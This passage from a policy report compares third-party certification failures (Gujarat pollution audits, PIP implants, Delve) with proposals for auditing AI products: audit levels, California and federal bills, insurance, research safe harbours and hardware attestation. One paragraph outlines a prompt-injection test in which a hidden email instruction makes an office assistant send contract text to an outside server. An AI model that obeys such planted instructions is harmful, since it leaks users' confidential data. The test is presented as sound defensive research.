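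Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters and from water pollution, while the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for emissions far above the limit, so more accurate reports changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

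The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. The study lasted two years, and the backcheckers might have started colluding with auditors later. Some false reporting also continued. Still, the old system produced reports that the regulator considered useless for enforcement, even though it had outside experts, accreditation and rotation, all of which might reassure a buyer.

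### The PIP breast implants

The Gujarat auditors misreported what they measured, but a certifier can also do what its rules require and still miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) could sell its breast implants with the CE mark because TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved its quality system. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had not declared. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived.

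French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A British government review concluded that the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no long-term threat to health from the gel. Many women had their implants removed. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

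Courts took longer to decide whether the certifier was responsible. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. A German patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, unless they had evidence that the product might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeals court nevertheless found TÜV negligent. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

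PIP's certificate covered its design documents and quality procedures, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management of AI. No auditor compared the documents with the contents of an implant, a check that would have exposed the fraud.

### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies quickly obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents, which software companies show their customers. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer whose employer had been a client, alleged in *Delve* that the start-up was producing fake compliance.

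IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a post by DeepDelver alleging that audit conclusions existed before the period under audit had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective despite missing evidence, for example on who had access to systems. Development Corporate, a business blog, repeats the claim that 99.8 per cent of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors.

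Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the post called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. On 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. By then the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Delve offered customers free repeat audits and removed some auditing firms from its network. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

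No court has tested these claims. Identical wording alone proves little, because auditors often use standard language and companies that use the same software may well have similar controls. Conclusions written before the end of the audit period would be much more serious, since a Type 2 report covers the whole period. Even if Delve's defence is entirely true, the software company that prepares the material and the auditor who signs the opinion can each say that the other was responsible for checking. Customers cannot tell from the report how much checking either of them did.

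### Electrical safety marks

Companies also pay for the safety marks on electrical goods, and these marks are widely regarded as a success. US workplace rules require most electrical equipment to have approval from a laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). UL is the best known of these laboratories. The laboratory tests samples against a published standard, including under faults such as a blocked fan or an overloaded circuit. Its inspectors then visit the factory without notice, usually several times a year, to check that the goods match the samples.

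The laboratory has several reasons to be strict. OSHA can withdraw the laboratory's recognition. Local electrical inspectors can reject equipment without an accepted mark, and many shops will not sell it, so a mark would lose much of its commercial value if it lost its reputation. If a kettle catches fire, the owner notices, an investigator can examine the remains, and the manufacturer may face a lawsuit.

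The evidence that the marks prevent fires is less rigorous than the evidence from Gujarat. Nobody has randomly assigned appliances to testing, and better wiring, building codes and materials have also made homes safer. Some marks are counterfeit. But for decades these laboratories have tested the products themselves and kept checking them after approval, which TRUSTe and TÜV did not do.

### What the better systems had in common

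The table compares the cases on the features that seem to matter most. Delve is missing because the facts are in dispute.

| System | Did the checker examine the product or its effects? | Were there surprise or repeat checks? | What did a checker risk by approving wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Partly; it relied mainly on members' own assessments | It skipped many yearly reviews | Very little until the FTC's case |
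| App privacy labels | Nobody checked before publication | Only by researchers | There was no checker |
| Gujarat, old system | Often not properly | Hardly any | Its licence on paper; the client's business if it reported honestly |
| Gujarat, new system | Yes | Yes, for 20 per cent of readings | Lower pay and possibly future work |
| PIP's certifier | No; it reviewed documents and procedures | Visits, with notice | Lawsuits that took years |
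| Electrical marks | Yes | Yes, at the factory | Official recognition and the value of its mark |

Manufacturers pay for electrical marks, and the marks still appear to work, so a certificate can be useful even when the seller pays for it. Seller payment becomes dangerous when the seller can also choose a lenient certifier and nobody checks the certifier's work. Paying auditors centrally would probably not have fixed the Gujarat audits on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that, without backchecks, a plant could still have bribed its auditor, and the auditor could have kept the higher fee without doing more work.

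Accreditation seems to have helped less than buyers might expect. Gujarat's auditors were licensed and TÜV was authorised to certify medical devices, but no one routinely repeated their checks to see whether a particular result was right.

The cases also differ in how easily outsiders can see a failure. An electrical fire leaves a burnt appliance, and even PIP's fraud came to light because surgeons saw ruptured implants. Factory pollution and the data an app sends are invisible without instruments, and false reports about them lasted until researchers took their own measurements. The example assistant's failures would also be hard to see, so a certifier would probably not learn from complaints that it had approved a faulty product.

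## What would let independent checking replace trust in the seller?

Anyone setting up independent checks of an AI product has to decide who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker can see and what happens when the product changes. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these details can matter more than the auditor's qualifications. Most current proposals cover developers of the most powerful models, so they would affect a small seller like the maker of the example assistant mainly through the company that hosts its model.

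### Private auditors with graded access

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI developers. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI wants AI companies to stop assessing themselves. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies.

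*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors get confidential access to a developer's systems, records and staff, then publish a summary of their conclusions. They would verify the company's own safety claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry best practice. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in it.

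| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Spends a few weeks on one system, testing several versions and seeing a little confidential information | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| 2, moderate | Spends months on one or more systems and on the company's practices, with a partial view inside the systems | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
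| 3 | Examines more of the company and takes less on trust, looking for deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rules out any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Auditors at the two lower levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. A company that hid evidence from its auditors, as PIP did, might pass an audit at either level. A buyer would at least know from the label that the auditor had relied on the company's word.

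Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a whole system by one part. An auditor could find a model host's main product well controlled, while another company connects the same model to a mailbox and a link-opening tool. Even switching on one new tool can change the risk. They therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. An auditor of the example assistant might write that text can leave only through the sending tool, provided that the product has only the six tools listed. If the seller added a calendar tool, the finding would lapse.

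The main objection is that companies would still pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm, and wait before taking jobs with companies they have audited. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. If that body repeated some of the auditors' tests, it could provide the check that Gujarat's old system lacked. They discuss the risks of charging the audited company and some alternatives, which they say urgently need exploring. Some contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI products and could gain business from the plan.

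### Verifiers designated by California

California has put a weaker version of outside checking into law. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law on registering AI auditors, AB 1405 (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the research group Fathom as the source of SB 813. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, backed both measures.

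The text of *SB 813* on GovBuddy (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and independence and propose the tests and methods they would use. The agency must also have procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor standards.

A verifier may charge its client market rates, but the client may not make the payment depend on the result. Verifiers still face the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors, because a disappointed client can hire someone else next time. The law does not require anyone to repeat a verifier's tests.

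Verifiers must send the state a yearly report on their methods and any changes in funding, but they do not have to report how any particular product did. A buyer of the example assistant might therefore learn how a verifier works without learning what it found. Companies also do not have to hire a verifier. During the debate on AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned that audits are costly and the field is still developing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

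According to an Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state commission write minimum standards for AI systems and stricter ones for companies that wanted to exceed the minimum. The final law instead mostly has the state evaluate the verifiers, who propose how to evaluate the products. That allows methods to change as fast as the technology, but verifiers may end up competing to offer the easiest test.

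### Whether passing should protect a company from lawsuits

SB 813 became law without its most disputed part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version let approved private bodies certify AI models and applications. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to prove otherwise.

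The argument for this presumption is that developers need a reason to pay for voluntary certification. The law firm Pillsbury told clients at the time that certification could become a strategic asset because of the legal protection. But the protection would have been most valuable to a careless developer with a lenient certifier. The presumption would also have put the burden of proof on victims, who cannot see how the product works.

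Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a judge or jury can consider it along with the other evidence. The audit can hurt a company as well as help it. For example, if an auditor had warned the assistant's seller about the link-opening tool and the seller had left it in place, a customer who lost a contract would want the jury to see the report.

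Some sellers may avoid audits for that reason. But a seller that has never allowed an audit will seem careless in court, especially if its competitors have. The compromise seems better than the original presumption, though it gives sellers less reason to pay for a test.

Even the 2025 version would probably not have protected the assistant's seller against a charge of deceiving buyers, because the presumption concerned whether a developer had been careful, and a careful developer can still publish a false statement.

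A later, stricter California bill would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (8 December 2026).

### Licensed verifiers and government evaluators in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require every large developer of frontier models to hire at least one federally licensed verifier, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The verifier would continually assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, to an acceptable level. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the federal standards centre CAISI would issue the licences and receive $100 million a year in funding.

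That draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. CBS News reported that OpenAI supports compulsory audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Hashim criticised as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026).

By early December Congress had three main proposals. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but the MONITOR Act's introduction date comes from Targeted News Service.

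| Proposal | Who tests | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verifiers | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not passed; no formal Republican co-sponsor |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verifiers | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act, Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, tested before a company uses or releases a model | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

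All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The main disagreement is over who does the testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that the government should license private testers because "the tests don't exist yet" and someone has to build them fast. Trahan's office similarly called private verifiers more agile than a federal regulator.

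But missing tests are a problem for private verifiers too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar framework from OpenAI for relying on audits and risk evaluations whose methods nobody had yet developed. Without a sound test, a licensed verifier could only offer an opinion, and it would have a financial incentive to favour its client.

Government evaluators avoid the client problem, because the developer neither chooses nor pays them. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act was meant to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff had argued in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), although the MONITOR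 Act relies on verification organisations to do the testing.

The strongest objection to government approval is that officials could use it arbitrarily. Supporters can answer that this already happens without a statute. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it more widely only after the administration agreed. Executive Order 14409 calls its review before release voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A statute could at least make the standard public and give developers grounds to appeal.

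Putting checks in place quickly is a harder problem. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. The White House task force on advanced AI is moving faster and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

None of this would involve testing the example assistant. An evaluator might examine the host's model thoroughly and never learn that an office-software company had connected it to a tool that opens links. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could have more effect, because it would hold developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the assistant leaked a supplier's contract, the supplier might count as a third party. The host would then have a reason to ask how its customers connect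 the model to tools.

### Insurers as the paymasters of testing

An insurer that covers AI losses has its own money at stake when it judges a product. Suppose it insures the assistant's seller against claims from customers. For every 100 such sellers, it expects two successful claims a year at $400,000 each, an average of $8,000 per seller. An engineer charges $3,000 to inspect the tools, and removing the dangerous ones cuts claims by three quarters. That saves the insurer $6,000, so it would pay for the inspection.

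Suppose that customers notice only one leak in ten. The expected cost falls to $800 and the inspection saves $600, so the insurer has no reason to order it, even though just as many contracts leak. Insurance therefore works best against losses that somebody notices, such as a deleted database, and poorly against data theft that goes unnoticed. A law that required sellers to keep logs and report leaks would make insurers stricter, because they would have to pay for more of the harm.

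Insurers also have to be willing to cover AI. Some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide these requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer has no reason to test a product if its policy excludes AI, and it may be liable for risks it never examined if the policy doesn't mention AI.

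Insurers also rely on most customers not suffering losses together, but one flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of insured sellers on the same day. Insurers can cap their payments or share the risk with other insurers, though a cap also weakens their reason to investigate. Even so, The Decoder reported the view that without government mandates, insurers and large business customers could push developers towards audits. A large bank can refuse to buy an untested assistant, and any test it demanded would also benefit a ten-person office with less influence.

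### Researchers who test without an invitation

Outsiders have exposed many of the false claims described earlier, including Snapchat's claim that messages disappeared and thousands of app privacy labels. The sellers had not chosen or hired these outsiders and could not dismiss them.

A researcher could test the example assistant in an afternoon. They would buy a subscription, fill a mailbox with invented contracts, and send that mailbox an email with hidden instructions telling the assistant to open an address on the researcher's server. If the text of a contract arrived there, the claim "Your data cannot leave your company" would be false, and no real customer would have lost anything.

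The researcher might still face legal trouble. A seller's terms may forbid attempts to get around its security, and the seller could close the researcher's account or sue. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law, but that policy does not bind companies or state prosecutors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

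Companies worry that criminals would claim the same protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour that depends on following established practice and preserves liability for real harm. For the assistant, the conditions could be quite simple and still exclude a thief who stole a real contract. Researchers would use their own accounts and invented data, stop if they reached anyone else's files, and give the seller time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

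Safe harbours cost a seller little, and researchers can repeat a test whenever the product changes. But researchers choose what interests them, so they are more likely to examine ChatGPT than an office assistant with 300 customers. They also see only what a customer sees, so they can prove the seller's claim false but can't inspect the permission layer to show that it is true.

### Technical ways to need less trust

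Technical proof that a seller is running the same system an auditor examined could let a buyer rely on the auditor without taking the seller's word for it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Brundage and dozens of other researchers, recommended audits, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents, audit trails in software, and secure hardware for AI so that outsiders could check developers' claims. Several of these ideas later became products, including the sealed servers behind Apple's and Meta's private AI features.

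Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, applied remote attestation to safety testing. Their design helps when a developer will not hand over its model and an auditor will not reveal its test questions:

1. The developer loads the model into a sealed environment, and the auditor loads the questions.
2. The software in the sealed environment runs the test, without showing either side the other's material.
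3. The hardware signs a statement that ties the score to that particular model and test.
4. A user can later check that a server is running the model that passed.

A prototype that signs benchmark scores ran typical safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which showed that the method is feasible. Signing a score does not make the benchmark any better. It proves only that the test took place and which model was tested, and physical tampering with the server could undermine even that proof.

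Auditable inference addresses the risk that a host might quietly replace the approved model with a cheaper one after an audit. In a simple version, the host publishes a fingerprint of its model and keeps a tamper-evident record of each answer. An auditor picks some answers at random and recomputes them. If the host used the wrong model for a fraction f of requests, k checks have a 1 − (1 − f)^k chance of catching at least one of them. If f is 1 per cent, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance. The number of checks needed does not grow with the host's traffic, so the cost per customer falls as the service grows.

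Recomputing an answer requires access to the model, and rounding differences between processors can make the result differ slightly even when the host made no error. The host can avoid sharing the model by producing a mathematical proof that it computed the answer correctly. For a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so recomputing a sample of answers is more practical for a busy service.

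The example assistant's main problem is in its permission layer, which is much smaller than a language model. The seller could run that layer in a sealed environment, and an auditor could read its code and publish the fingerprint of the approved version. The employee's device would connect only to that version.

The seller would also have to give the mailbox credential only to the sealed software. Otherwise, another program with a copy of the credential could send mail without passing through the approved layer, and every attestation would still succeed. If the credential were restricted this way, the buyer would rely on the auditor and the chip maker for the claim about sending mail, and much less on the seller.

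### Who would check the example assistant

The table applies each design to the assistant, including some that its seller would have to adopt voluntarily.

| Design | Who tests | Who pays | What a buyer can read | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI-style audit | An auditor with access to code and records | The seller, unless another payment model emerges | A summary with its level and assumptions | Findings lapse if an important assumption changes |
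| California verifier | A designated verifier that the seller chooses | The seller, at market rates | Possibly only the verifier's methods | The law requires no new test |
| US federal bills | Verifiers or government evaluators, at the model host | The host or the government | Little or nothing about the assistant | Only changes to the host's model matter |
| Insurance | The insurer or its chosen tester | The seller, through its premium | Often only that the seller has cover | The insurer decides, perhaps at renewal |
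| Safe harbour | Any researcher who is interested | The researcher, or the seller through a reward | Whatever the researcher publishes | Anyone can test again |
| Sealed permission layer | An auditor, then the employee's device | The seller | The approved fingerprint and the auditor's statement | The device refuses the new version until an auditor approves it |

Cost is the biggest obstacle for a small seller. A large developer can spread the cost of a months-long audit over millions of customers, but a seller that serves 300 offices might have to pass on a large sum to each. The small seller could ask for a much narrower audit that covers the tools, the credentials and the permission layer. If it also kept the permission layer separate and seldom changed it, most releases would need only a check that the layer and the list of tools had not changed.

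App directory operators could make this even cheaper by adapting the Gujarat design. An operator such as Google or Anthropic, whose directory already lists other companies' tools, would charge every seller a flat fee, pay the auditors from a common fund and assign them at random. Other engineers would repeat a fifth of the inspections without notice, and auditors who missed problems would earn less. Sellers would still pay for the audits, but they could not choose a lenient auditor or threaten to switch to another. The operator would also have to be strict with its own products, which might be a reason to have someone else run the fund.
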